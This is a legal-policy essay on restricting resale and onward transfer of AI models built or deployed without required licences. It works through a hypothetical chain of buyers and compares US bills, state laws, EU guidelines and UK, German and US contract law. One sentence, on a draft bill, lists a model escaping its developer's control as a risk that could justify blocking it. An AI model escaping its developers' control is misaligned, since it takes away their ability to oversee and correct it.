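# Restricting the resale and onward transfer of AI models built, obtained or deployed in breach of licensing rules

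## What a licensing breach is and what can be passed on

A licensing regime for artificial intelligence requires companies to get official permission to build, release or export certain AI models. Governments have long run such regimes for medicines, aircraft and banks, and all of them have to deal with people who fail to get permission or ignore its conditions. A fine punishes the breach, but the AI model still exists and other people may already have it, including some who paid for it honestly. Restrictions on resale and onward transfer determine whether anyone may go on to sell the model, copy it, modify it or offer it as a service, and what happens to people who acquired it without knowing about the breach.

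A breach here means building, obtaining or deploying a model without a permission that public rules require, or against the conditions of that permission. A restricted model is one whose transfer or use the law limits because of such a breach. Developers also attach private licences to their models, usually in a contract with the user. A private licence might forbid commercial use or the training of a competing model. If the user breaks it, the developer can sue or let the matter drop, but the developer cannot waive a public rule, because it has no authority to grant the permission that the rule requires. Either kind of breach can occur without the other. A company may sell a model under a sound contract even though it had no permission to train the model, and a customer may violate the private terms of a model that the government has approved.

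In a hypothetical chain of five parties, company A trains a model without a licence that the law required and sells the weights to company B for $40 million. B fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of specialised data, and licenses the result to C for $5 million a year. C runs it on its own servers and sells access to D, a firm that makes software for hospitals. Meanwhile, somebody leaks a copy of the weights, and E gets it from a model hub, a website that hosts weight files for download.

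### Building, deploying and obtaining

A's first breach was training the model without permission. A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would impose duties on companies at this stage but would not require approval for the training itself. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Once a company takes steps to start the training run, it would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data or weights on request. The stricter Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from the risks, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey, *Priorities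 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

A's second breach is deployment. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, to deploy a system is to release it, sell it or otherwise provide access to it outside the developer's custody, including through open-source release. A developer that has not met its testing duties may not deploy, so A's sale to B is banned just as a public chatbot or a free download would be. The fine is at least $1 million for each day of the violation, but the wording leaves open whether an unlawful sale is a violation for one day or for as long as the buyer has the model. A's minimum fine is $1 million if the violation lasts one day, but would exceed the sale price after forty days if the violation continues. The bill also has no clause on whether the sale is valid or whether B must return the model.

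Some proposals would let the government block a model without requiring developers to get permission first, and under these A might have committed no breach. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated a draft of this type in Congress in October 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. Until the judge ruled, a sale like A's would not breach any permission requirement. A buyer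 would have no register of approvals to check, and a court might later block the model it had paid for.

When a model is obtained unlawfully, its developer may have done nothing wrong. Someone may send the weights abroad without an export licence, or an employee or intruder may copy the file. A model can also be extracted without the file, by sending it a very large number of questions over the network and training an imitation on the answers. At present extraction mostly violates the operator's private terms, and it breaches public rules only where a statute or regulation forbids it. In all these cases the developer is likely to want restrictions on resale and transfer, whereas a developer that had itself broken the rules would fight them. A thief has also bought nothing, so there may be no contract for a court to strike down.

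Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan is an outlier because it would license the company. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress itself would have to authorise any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, a new federal body would charter smaller ones, and every charter would come up for renewal after ten years. High-risk systems would also need their own approval before release. If a company traded without its charter, its models might still have passed every test, and the case for taking them away from customers would be weaker than the case against B, whose model itself lacked approval.

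### What changes hands

B received a weight file. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international AI rules, describes them as parameters that scale the signals passing through a neural network and so determine how an input becomes an output. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without A's help, and A has no technical means of disabling B's copy unless A built one in beforehand.

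C received a modified model, which B made by changing the weights of A's. Fine-tuning is the usual method, but a developer can also compress a model so that it runs on cheaper machines, or merge the weights of several models into one. The resulting file differs from A's, often in every number, but most of the model's ability still comes from A's training run. Modification can also trigger separate duties. The American AI Security Act, a House bill from November 2026, would require developers to submit a covered model to the National Security Agency before its first release and again before they deploy it after substantial modifications, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. B's version might then need a review even if A's original had passed one.

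D has hosted access, meaning it uses the model over a network while the weights stay on C's servers, so it has no file to copy, leak or return. Of the things that can be passed on, hosted access is the easiest to stop, because C can end it within minutes. Stopping it also does the most immediate harm to bystanders, in this case hospitals that have never heard of A.

Nobody in the chain has a distilled model yet, but D could make one by collecting the answers it gets from C and training a smaller model on them. The smaller model may reproduce much of what the original can do without containing a copy of its weights, so a rule about copies and modified versions would probably not cover it. California's S.B. 1047 had roughly that kind of rule. It required the ability to shut down a model and its derivatives, which CSIS describes as copies or plainly modified versions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed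 the bill in September 2024, and CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

Much of the law on unlawful sales developed around physical goods, which are a misleading comparison for model weights because weights can be copied. If A sells B a car that A had no right to sell, a court can order B to return it, and B then has no car. With weights, A keeps the original and B gets a duplicate. By the end of the chain there are at least six files: A's original, the copy B bought, B's fine-tuned version, C's copy of that version, the file on the hub and E's download. If B returns or deletes the file it bought, five remain, including B's fine-tuned version. A can also sell the same weights again, and B could keep a backup, which a court would find hard to disprove. An order to return the goods resolves most of the problem for a car, but it achieves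 very little for weights unless it applies to every copy and bars people from using any that aren't returned or deleted.

Lawyers can attack a transfer in several ways, which differ in whom they affect. A void sale has no legal effect from the start. A voidable sale is valid until someone entitled to set it aside does so. An unenforceable sale remains valid, but a court will not enforce it for the party in breach. A dealing ban forbids people to sell, use, host or pass on an item, whether or not their contract is valid.

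The choice matters most for E, who has no contract with anyone in the chain. If a legislature voided every agreement from A to D, E would still be running the model, whereas a dealing ban would apply to E directly. A pending bill, the China FIREWALL Act, works this way on a small scale, although its restrictions depend on a model's origin rather than on a breach. It would bar Chinese-developed models with publicly available weights from government devices, and MeriTalk reports that it would also stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. Under such a rule, an agency in D's position could lose its supplier without ever having held the model's weights.

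### Where licensing stands in December 2026

The United States has no general licensing statute for AI models. State laws such as California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act require safety plans and disclosure but do not require permission. In Congress, the closest thing to a true licence is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime with approval before release, and discusses it alongside a bipartisan discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act and a revised version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill on federal oversight of advanced models. Anthropic has also promised to rewrite the part of its own draft bill that overrides state laws, after criticism from safety advocates, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after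 a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The next Congress will be friendlier to them, since the November elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But President Trump remains hostile to anything that might slow the industry, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

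| Proposal | Status on 4 December 2026 | Condition for releasing a model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill, September 2025 | Developer takes part in federal testing; no approval step | Text of the bill |
| American AI Security Act | House bill, November 2026 | Security review of 30 days, extendable by 30; release may go ahead if the government misses its deadline | MeriTalk |
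| MONITOR Act | Senate bill, December 2026 | Official approval | Hashim and colleagues |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Model meets government standards; Commerce Secretary can block it | Hashim and colleagues |
| National AI Charter Act | Framework, no bill yet | Company has a charter; high-risk systems need approval | Broadband Breakfast |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | No prior permission; a judge can block on Commerce's request | Baker Botts |

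The executive branch has acted without a licensing statute. An order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models, yet ten days later the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to force two hosted Anthropic models offline for nearly three weeks. OpenAI then held back the general launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until the administration cleared it in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an advocacy piece by a think tank opposed to the administration, treats these steps together as de facto licensing. That seems a fair description of the effect on developers, but B could hardly check a model against the government's conditions before buying it, because the administration has not published the framework it applies. The European Union has no general licensing requirement for training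 or selling a model either, though its AI Act lets authorities act against a model already on the market, including by having it recalled. No AI licensing statute in force appears to void the sale of a model because its developer lacked permission. A court deciding today whether B still owes A any of the $40 million would therefore have to apply the general law of illegal contracts.

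## Deciding which models and persons the restriction covers

A statute could replace general contract law with restrictions written for AI models, but its drafters would have to decide which original models, which descendants of those models and which people the restrictions cover. If company B has fine-tuned a model that company A built in breach of licensing rules, a restriction on A's file alone would let B go on selling its version. Extending the restriction to every model derived from A's, however indirectly, would affect companies that have had no dealings with A.

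Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has the most useful wording to start from. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science. The July text may change. Trahan announced a rewrite in November but had not released its full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

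Section 8 would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model if any of these presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The bill does not require permission to train or release a model, and it licenses only the outside organisations that assess the largest developers. Section 8 would therefore not cover a harmless model that A had trained without a licence required by another statute, but it could cover a dangerous model that was fully licensed. A drafter working on a licensing regime can borrow the wording on descendants and persons but has to supply a different trigger.

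### Choosing the original models

An order can name only a model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. This measure is useful because a developer can estimate it before the training run starts, and nobody has to agree on what the model can do. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations in 2028 could well be more capable than A's and still be exempt. The FRONTIER Act would make this worse over time, because it lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

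A rival House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, sets its thresholds in dollars instead. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers a system if training it cost more than $100 million at U.S. cloud prices and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. On that description, a system in its first year on the market would be exempt because it has no revenue from the previous year, and a model that its developer gives away would be exempt however dangerous it is. The revenue test is a poor way to decide which weights should stop circulating, though it may make sense for deciding which companies can afford compliance.

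Choosing which models to cover is easier under a licensing statute, which must already define the models that need permission. The restriction can cover any of those that lack it. Drafters still have to decide when the restriction begins. It could apply to A's model automatically from the day A breached the rules, or only once the government names the model, as the FRONTIER Act requires for its emergency orders. An automatic rule covers sales A makes before a regulator notices the breach, but B has no list to check. A sensible compromise would bind A automatically, because A knows whether it has a licence, and bind everyone else once a published order names the model.

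### Choosing the descendants

By default, an order under the FRONTIER Act applies to any model made by modifying the weights of the model named in the order. The bill gives fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, quantization, pruning and merging as examples.

A popular shortcut for fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file, called an adapter, which the computer uses to calculate a correction to the weights when it runs the model. Suppose one layer of A's model is a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 weights. Changing it directly means storing 100 million new numbers. An adapter could instead store two grids of 10,000 by 16, or 320,000 numbers in all, which the computer multiplies together to get the correction. B could then send C only the adapter, and C could combine it with a leaked copy of A's weights. The combination is surely a modified model, but an adapter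 on its own is hardly a model, so a drafter who wants to stop the trade in adapters has to mention them.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Quantization stores each weight less precisely to save space. A model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 200 gigabytes at 4 bits. The conversion changes nearly every number in the file, but it needs very little computing and the model behaves much as before. Pruning removes weights that contribute little to the results, to make the model cheaper to run.

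Merging often means averaging the models' weights number by number. The default rule reaches furthest here because it sets no minimum share. If a hobbyist merges 95% of a lawful model with 5% of A's, the result is a modified model under the bill, though the lawful model is unaffected. Hobbyists often merge models that are themselves merges, so the share of A's weights can shrink quickly. The bill doesn't specify how many generations of modification the rule covers. A court would probably treat a modification of a modification as covered, since otherwise C could escape the rule by fine-tuning B's version once more, but a licensing statute should state this explicitly.

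A different rule applies to distilled models. An order also covers a model developed after the government serves the order on the developer, if the model's training relied "in substantial part" on the named model's outputs, weights or internal representations. Internal representations are the intermediate values a network computes between receiving an input and producing an answer. A smaller model can learn by matching them, and this usually teaches it more than the answers alone would. However, its developer normally needs the original weights to obtain them.

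The restriction covers a modified model whether B made it before or after the order, but it does not cover a distilled model that D finished the day before. The reason is probably fairness, since D had no warning, whereas B's file still contains most of what A built. The distinction is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a distilled model is no less dangerous if it was finished before the order. The bill allows the Secretary to name further models by amending the order, but they must be frontier models, and a small distilled model may fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. If a training run straddles the date of service, D could also argue that it had already developed the model and was only refining it.

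The distillation clause also has a gap, because it covers training on a model "identified in the order", and the order would identify A's model. D trains on answers from C, which runs B's modified version. Unless the Secretary has named B's version as well, D can plausibly say that it trained on a different model.

It is unclear how much counts as "substantial". Suppose D trains a model on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of ordinary web text, then on 20 billion tokens of answers from C's service. The answers make up only 0.2% of the data, but they could account for much of the model's skill at the tasks that made A's model worth restricting. D would not be covered if "substantial" refers to the share of data, but may well be if it refers to what the model learned. Dropping the word would catch developers who train on some answers from A's model without knowing it, since those answers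 will have spread across the web. A better definition would cover anyone who deliberately collects more than a stated quantity of a restricted model's outputs for training, and also any model that owes a dangerous ability mainly to such outputs.

A 2025 version of the RAISE bill in the New York State Senate, S. 6953-A, used another definition. It counted a model as a frontier model if somebody had made it by applying "knowledge distillation" to a model that cost over $100 million and took over 10^26 operations to train. It defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. This definition has no cut-off date and no "substantial part" requirement, so it would cover D's model even if D finished early. But it would not cover a distilled model as large as the original, or one distilled from another distilled model.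 It would also miss a specialist model that copied only A's ability in, say, virology, if a court took "similar capabilities" to mean similar in every area.

### Choosing the people

An order under the FRONTIER Act binds the developer, its affiliates, and the successors and assigns of both. It also binds any other person who has actual notice of the order and acts in concert or participation with one of them in the activity the order restricts. The rule on descendants is separate, so an order can apply to a model without binding the company that runs it.

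The July text defines affiliates as entities that control, or are controlled by, another entity "through an intermediary", whereas company lawyers normally write "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the definition covers a subsidiary of a company's subsidiary but not a subsidiary the company owns directly. A court would probably avoid that reading, and a subsidiary that knew of the order would usually be acting in concert with its parent anyway, but a licensing statute should not repeat the mistake.

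B's position is much less certain. An assign is someone who has received a right from another person. B can argue that it bought a copy, that A still has the original and the right to sell it again, and that a customer doesn't take over its supplier's legal position. The government can reply that B received weights and permission to use them from A, and that the clause would achieve little if A could avoid it by selling copies before the order arrived. B seems to have the better argument. "Successors and assigns" usually describes people who take over a business or a legal position, and if everyone who acquired a copy were an assign, much of the clause about acting in concert would be unnecessary.

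The clause about acting in concert closely follows Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs court injunctions. Judges have long read that rule as not covering independent outsiders. In *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945), the Supreme Court let a labour order against a company's "successors and assigns" stand, but held that its effect on any of them would depend on their relations with the company and their behaviour. Congress could write a broader rule for AI models, but if it uses Rule 65's wording, courts will probably give that wording its usual meaning. If A still sends B updates or collects a share of its revenue, B is likely acting in concert with A once it learns of the order, but B is probably acting alone if it paid its $40 million and has had no contact with A since.

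Whether an order binds C depends on B's status. C pays B $5 million a year for the model, which appears to be participation, but it counts only if B is on the list. If B is an assign, the order binds C as soon as C has notice. If B is only a customer, C is acting in concert with an outsider and is free to continue. Neither E, who downloaded the leaked copy, nor the model hub has a connection with anyone on the list. The order would therefore apply to A's model without binding E or the hub, which are the most likely to spread it.

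Another weakness is that the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders, subject to redactions, but not the provisional orders that come before them. The provisional stage can last weeks, and B and C might not know about the order during that time unless A or the government told them. A would have little reason to tell them quickly.

Commerce could avoid some of these arguments by issuing an order against B itself, but only if B is a frontier developer, meaning an entity that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If "the developer" can be anyone in the chain, B inherits A's total and becomes a frontier developer after even brief fine-tuning. If the phrase refers to a single developer improving its own model, B counts only its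 own computing and stays far below the threshold. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office slightly favours the broader reading, because it describes the count as covering "any subsequent substantial modification" without specifying who makes it. The summary does not discuss descendants or the list of persons bound.

New York's 2025 RAISE bill, in its State Senate version, handled outright sales more neatly. If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none for itself, the buyer became the "large developer" and took on the duties from then on. The clause would stop A from escaping regulation by selling the model to a company that had never trained one. It would not cover B, which bought a copy while A kept the rights. A seller and buyer could also choose who carried the duties, because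 A would remain responsible if it kept even one minor right. Selling everything to an empty shell would be riskier, because the bill also directed courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had deliberately and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and the structure would frustrate recovery. Legislators amended the bill after this version, so the transfer clause is best treated as a drafting model unless the final text of the Act confirms it.

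Defining people by what they control would be simpler for a licensing regime. A rule could bind anyone who has the weights of a restricted model, modified or not, or who sells access to it, from the moment they receive notice. It would cover B, C, E and the hub, and nobody would need to litigate the meaning of "assign".

### A small modification to a large model

Suppose A used 2 × 10^26 operations to train its model, and B used 10^24, or 0.5% as many, to fine-tune it. If A's computing cost $200 million, B's would have cost about $1 million at the same price. Several laws and proposals set computing thresholds, but their rules for a developer like B differ.

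California's vetoed S.B. 1047 classed a fine-tuned copy of a covered model as a "derivative" if the fine-tuning used less than 3 × 10^25 operations. If the fine-tuning used at least that many and the computing cost more than $10 million, the copy became a covered model in its own right, and whoever had fine-tuned it took on a developer's duties. B used a thirtieth of the operations threshold, so its version would have been a derivative of A's. But A's duty to be able to shut down derivatives covered only those under A's control, which did not include B's version.

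The European Commission chose a relative measure in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models under the AI Act. Somebody who modifies a model becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For A's model that is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, or 67 times what B used. Modifiers often don't know the original figure, and a developer without a licence might prefer not to disclose it. The guidelines therefore allow a substitute threshold, which is a third of 10^25 operations for the most powerful class of models and is also more than B used.

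| Rule | Is B's modified model covered? | Does B take on a developer's duties? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Yes, if an order names A's model | Unclear; depends on whether A's computing counts towards B's total |
| S.B. 1047, vetoed 2024 | Yes, as a derivative | No; B used a thirtieth of the required computing |
| European Commission guidelines, 2025 | The one-third line doesn't decide this | No; B used 0.5% |
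| RAISE bill, S. 6953-A, 2025 | Unclear; the definition doesn't mention fine-tuning | No; B spent too little and bought only a copy |
| AI Kill Switch Act, 2026 | No, unless an operator earns $500 million a year from it | No, for the same reason |

The European line allocates duties between A and B, so the last column does not imply that B's model should be free of restrictions. The line would be a poor test of which descendants to restrict, because the models that needed the least extra computing are generally the closest to the original. A quantized copy needs almost none and can do nearly everything that A's model can. A law that restricted only modifications using more than a third of the original computing would exempt near-duplicates and restrict the models that had changed most.

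Now suppose B had used 7 × 10^25 operations, or 35% of A's total. The European guidelines would make B a provider, and S.B. 1047 would have made it a developer if the work cost enough. That seems right, since B has done enough to create risks that A could not have tested for. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order naming A's model would still apply to B's, which also seems right because B's version started with A's weights. A licensing regime can both restrict descendants, however large the modifier's share of computing, and use a threshold like the European one to decide when a modifier needs its own licence.

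Any such scheme will cover some models it shouldn't and miss some it should. If it covers too much, regulators will receive many requests to exempt harmless models, such as merges with a trace of A's weights, or pruned versions that can do only one narrow task and show no dangerous abilities in testing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary's order can depart from the default on descendants and can be limited to particular people, particular uses, or models without specified safeguards. The Secretary could therefore exempt D's hospital software while stopping C from selling general access. If officials repeatedly grant the same exemption, the definition is too broad and they should narrow it.

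Models that a scheme wrongly leaves out are harder to detect, because their owners have no reason to contact the regulator. The best evidence would come from testing the models on the market after an order takes effect. If other companies still offer models with the restricted model's unusual abilities and characteristic errors, the order has probably missed some descendants. A burst of distillation just before the government serves an order, or a sale to an unrelated company in the same week, would also be suspicious. If a regime exempted modifications that used less than a fixed share of the original computing, regulators should expect unusually many developers to report a figure just under that share.

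## Making the transfer void, voidable or unenforceable

Once a statute defines which models and people it covers, it must also set the consequences for their deals, such as A's $40 million sale to B and B's $5 million licence to C. It could make the contracts void, voidable or unenforceable, as legislatures have done for company takeovers, financial services and securities trading. The wording of those laws varies widely. Depending on which wording an AI statute borrowed, A might lose the whole price or keep it, and B might get a refund and still have a working model.

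### What happens to the contract, the price and the title

For example, if A's sale of a car to B is void, B never became the owner and never owed the price. B can't demand a refund under the contract, because there is no contract, but it can usually recover the money through restitution, because A has no legal basis for keeping it. B normally has to give back the car in exchange. If B has already sold the car to C, C generally gets no title, because B had none to pass on, though many legal systems make exceptions for innocent purchasers.

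If the sale is voidable, B owns the car until someone entitled to set the sale aside does so, and an innocent C who buys it before then usually keeps it. Setting the sale aside takes effect retroactively. Under section 142 of the German Civil Code, in the German Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, an avoided transaction counts as void from the outset. The law also treats anyone who should have known that the transaction was open to challenge as if they should have known it was void.

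If the sale is only unenforceable, B owns the car and can sell it, but A can't sue for any unpaid part of the price. If B paid in full in advance, A keeps the money, so a legislature that wants to take away A's profit has to add a right to a refund.

### Sales that are void for everyone

Under section 13 of the UK's *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, a "notifiable acquisition" that the parties complete without the Secretary of State's approval is void, whether or not they meant to break the law. The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act guidance on acquisitions* (2023) warns that the acquirer may also face civil or criminal penalties.

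Artificial intelligence is one of the 17 sectors in which acquisitions can require notification, according to *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, a summary by the law firm Stevens & Bolton. But mandatory notification covers only acquisitions of companies and similar entities. For asset sales, notification is voluntary, according to *National Security And Investment Act 2021*, a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin. If an investor bought control of A without approval, the purchase would be void. If it bought only A's weights, the sale would be valid, although the government could call it in for review and might order the parties to undo it. The Act's examples of assets include algorithms, source code and software, so weights very probably qualify.

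Making a transfer void works better for shares than for model weights. A share has value only because the law gives its owner the right to vote and receive dividends, and the company keeps a register of its owners, so a buyer whose purchase is void loses everything it bought. A weight file, however, keeps working on the buyer's computers whatever a court decides about the sale.

Respectus' *Foreign Trade and Payments Act* (2013), an English version of the German statute, voids any legal transaction made without a required licence, unless the government licenses it later. The Act defines goods to include software and technology, so it could void a sale of model weights to a foreign buyer if German rules required a licence for the sale itself. If only the delivery needs a licence, section 16 allows a court to order the seller to perform once the licence arrives, which suggests that the contract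 survives.

For some takeovers, section 15(4) of the Act also forbids anyone to give the buyer certain security-sensitive information, including stored data, while the transfer of the company is waiting for clearance and so has no legal effect. Breaking this ban is punishable by up to five years in prison. The ban implies that invalidity alone is not enough to protect information.

Most German contracts fall under a more general rule, section 134 of the Civil Code. It makes a transaction that violates a statutory prohibition void, "unless the statute leads to a different conclusion". Courts must therefore work out the prohibition's purpose. A teaching text from the University of Siegen explains that a contract remains valid if the prohibition is aimed only at the time, place or people involved in making it, and not at its result. The standard example is a sale after the legal closing time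 for shops. Jura Online's *Verstoß gegen Verbotsgesetze*, a German study guide, adds the rule of thumb that a contract is usually void if the prohibition binds both parties and usually valid if it binds only one.

On this approach, A's sale might well survive a badly drafted AI statute. A statute that only forbids training a model without permission does not cover selling it afterwards. If the statute forbids developers to sell unlicensed models, it binds A but not B, so under the rule of thumb the contract would stand, though a court could still find that the statute's purpose required otherwise. If the statute forbids anyone to sell or buy an unlicensed model, the contract would almost certainly be void. A legislature that wants German courts to treat such sales as void should therefore prohibit buying as well as selling, or state in the statute that the sale is void.

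German law also treats the contract of sale and the transfer of ownership as separate transactions. If a contract for a car is void, B may still own the car but have a duty to transfer it back. Section 817 of the Code can block a claim for its return if the claimant also broke the law. Between 2013 and 2015 the Federal Court of Justice rejected several claims over building work that the parties had hidden from the tax authorities, first by customers for defects, then by a builder for payment, and finally by a customer for a refund. If B knew that A had no licence and the statute bound them both, the same reasoning could let A keep the $40 million. That might deter buyers, but it would leave the profit with the company that built the model illegally.

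### Rules that work against only one party

The UK's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* avoids this result by protecting only the customer. If a firm makes an agreement while carrying on a regulated business without authorisation, section 26 makes the agreement unenforceable against the customer, who can recover any money or property handed over, plus compensation for loss. Under section 28(9), the offence doesn't otherwise invalidate the agreement, so the customer can still enforce it against the firm.

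An AI statute with this wording would allow B to reclaim $40 million from A, or to keep the deal and insist on the updates A had promised. A could ask the court to let it keep the money, or enforce the agreement, if that would be just and equitable. The court would have to consider whether A reasonably believed it was acting lawfully. A company would have a decent argument if it trained a model just over a computing threshold because of an honest measuring error, but not if it never applied for a licence.

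If B takes the refund, section 28(7) requires it to return any property it received. But B can return the model weights and keep a copy. B could also argue that it may keep its fine-tuned version, because it didn't receive that from A. It would then have a $40 million model and have paid only for the fine-tuning.

Section 28(8) could produce the opposite result. If property has passed to a third party, the Act substitutes its value at the time of the original transfer. B has given C a version of the weights, so A could argue that B owes their full value. If $40 million was a fair price, the two claims would cancel out and B would get nothing. Substituting value makes sense for a car that B had sold to C, since B would have C's money in its place. But B still has the weights and can go on licensing them. An AI statute that borrowed this rule would need to specify what counts as returning a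 model.

Section 27 is useful for longer chains because it covers an authorised firm whose agreement with a customer resulted from the work of an unauthorised third party, often a broker. That agreement is also unenforceable against the customer, and a court deciding whether to uphold it anyway must consider whether the firm knew of the third party's breach. An AI statute could treat B in the same way. C could then reclaim its $5 million if B knew that A had no licence. If B did not know, it would have a good chance of keeping the money.

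Many contracts can be at stake. Birkett Long's *Timeshare credit agreements worth £47m may be unenforceable* describes a bank that made more than 1,400 loans through a broker who lacked the right authorisation. The bank said it hadn't meant to break the rule, and the Financial Conduct Authority approved the loans afterwards. A company selling access to a popular model could have far more customers, and most would probably prefer a working service to a refund.

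American securities law takes a similar approach but uses the word "void". Section 29(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, applies to contracts that violate the Act or whose performance would involve a violation. Such a contract is void as regards the rights of the violator and of any outsider who acquired rights under it with "actual knowledge of the facts" that made it unlawful. In *Mills v. Electric Auto-Lite* (1970), the Supreme Court read this as letting the innocent party choose whether to cancel, which in effect makes the contract voidable by that party.

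The U.S. Code uses the same formula for contracts with investment advisers. The Supreme Court held in *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979) that a client who cancels such a contract can recover what it paid, less the value of anything the adviser provided. If B had used the model for two years and collected $10 million from C, that deduction could be large, because a court might well decide that B had already received much of what it paid for.

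The outsider must acquire rights under the unlawful contract itself. A company that took over B's contract with A, knowing the facts, would lose its rights. But C has its own contract with B, and C's knowledge of A's breach would not affect that contract unless the licensing statute also forbade B to supply the model. If it did, B would be a violator too and could no longer sue C for the annual fee.

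An "actual knowledge" test protects careless buyers and gives them a reason not to investigate. A buyer of a $40 million model can easily ask for a copy of the licence. A test that also covered what a reasonable buyer would have discovered would suit AI better, at least for commercial deals.

### When the statute is silent

If a licensing statute doesn't mention contracts, judges have to decide how a breach of the statute affects the contract. In England, the leading case is *Patel v Mirza* (2016). Mr Patel gave Mr Mirza £620,000 to bet on a bank's share price using inside information. The information never arrived and Mirza never placed the bets, but he kept the money. The Supreme Court ordered him to repay it, even though Patel had paid it for a criminal purpose.

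The majority rejected the old approach, which asked whether the claimant had to rely on his own illegal conduct to make his case. A court should look instead at the purpose of the law the parties broke, any other public policies involved, and whether refusing the claim would be proportionate. The majority also thought that people should normally be able to recover money they paid under an illegal contract, since repayment puts the parties back where they started.

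On this approach, A would struggle to sue B for an unpaid part of the price, because enforcing the sale would reward the conduct that the licensing rule forbids. A would have a better chance if its breach were trivial, such as filing a correct application a week late. B could probably recover its $40 million if A never delivered the weights. The claim is harder after delivery, because B then has a model and perhaps two years of revenue from it, whereas Patel had received nothing from Mirza that he could give back. An English court would probably make B account for those benefits before it ordered a refund.

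American courts often follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), which has a rule for unlicensed parties. A promise to pay them is unenforceable if the licensing requirement has a regulatory purpose and the public policy behind it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing the promise. A safety licence for AI models would easily meet the first condition, but a licence that exists only to raise revenue would not. On the second condition, the parties could argue about how serious A's breach was.

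Judges are reluctant to treat a contract as void when the statute doesn't say it is and voiding it would hurt the people the statute protects. In *A.C. Frost v. Coeur d'Alene Mines* (1941, reproduced on FindLaw), a mining company refused to honour an option it had granted to buy its stock. It argued that the option was void because the stock should have been registered under the Securities Act of 1933, which is separate from the statute containing section 29(b). The Idaho Supreme Court agreed, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed, noting that no provision of the Act declared such contracts void and that the Act's purpose was to protect investors.

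### Whether anyone owns the weights

Voiding a sale of goods returns ownership to the seller, but it isn't clear that anyone owns model weights. The seller and the buyer certainly own their respective servers and hard drives. A right in the numbers themselves, if there is one, would also let the seller object to copies on other people's machines.

Copyright protects most software, but Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that it probably doesn't protect model weights in the United States. Copyright requires a human author, and the U.S. Copyright Office has refused to register material when a machine determined its creative elements. Engineers choose the training data and the method, but an automated process sets the individual weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are close to being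 a procedure for turning an input into an output.

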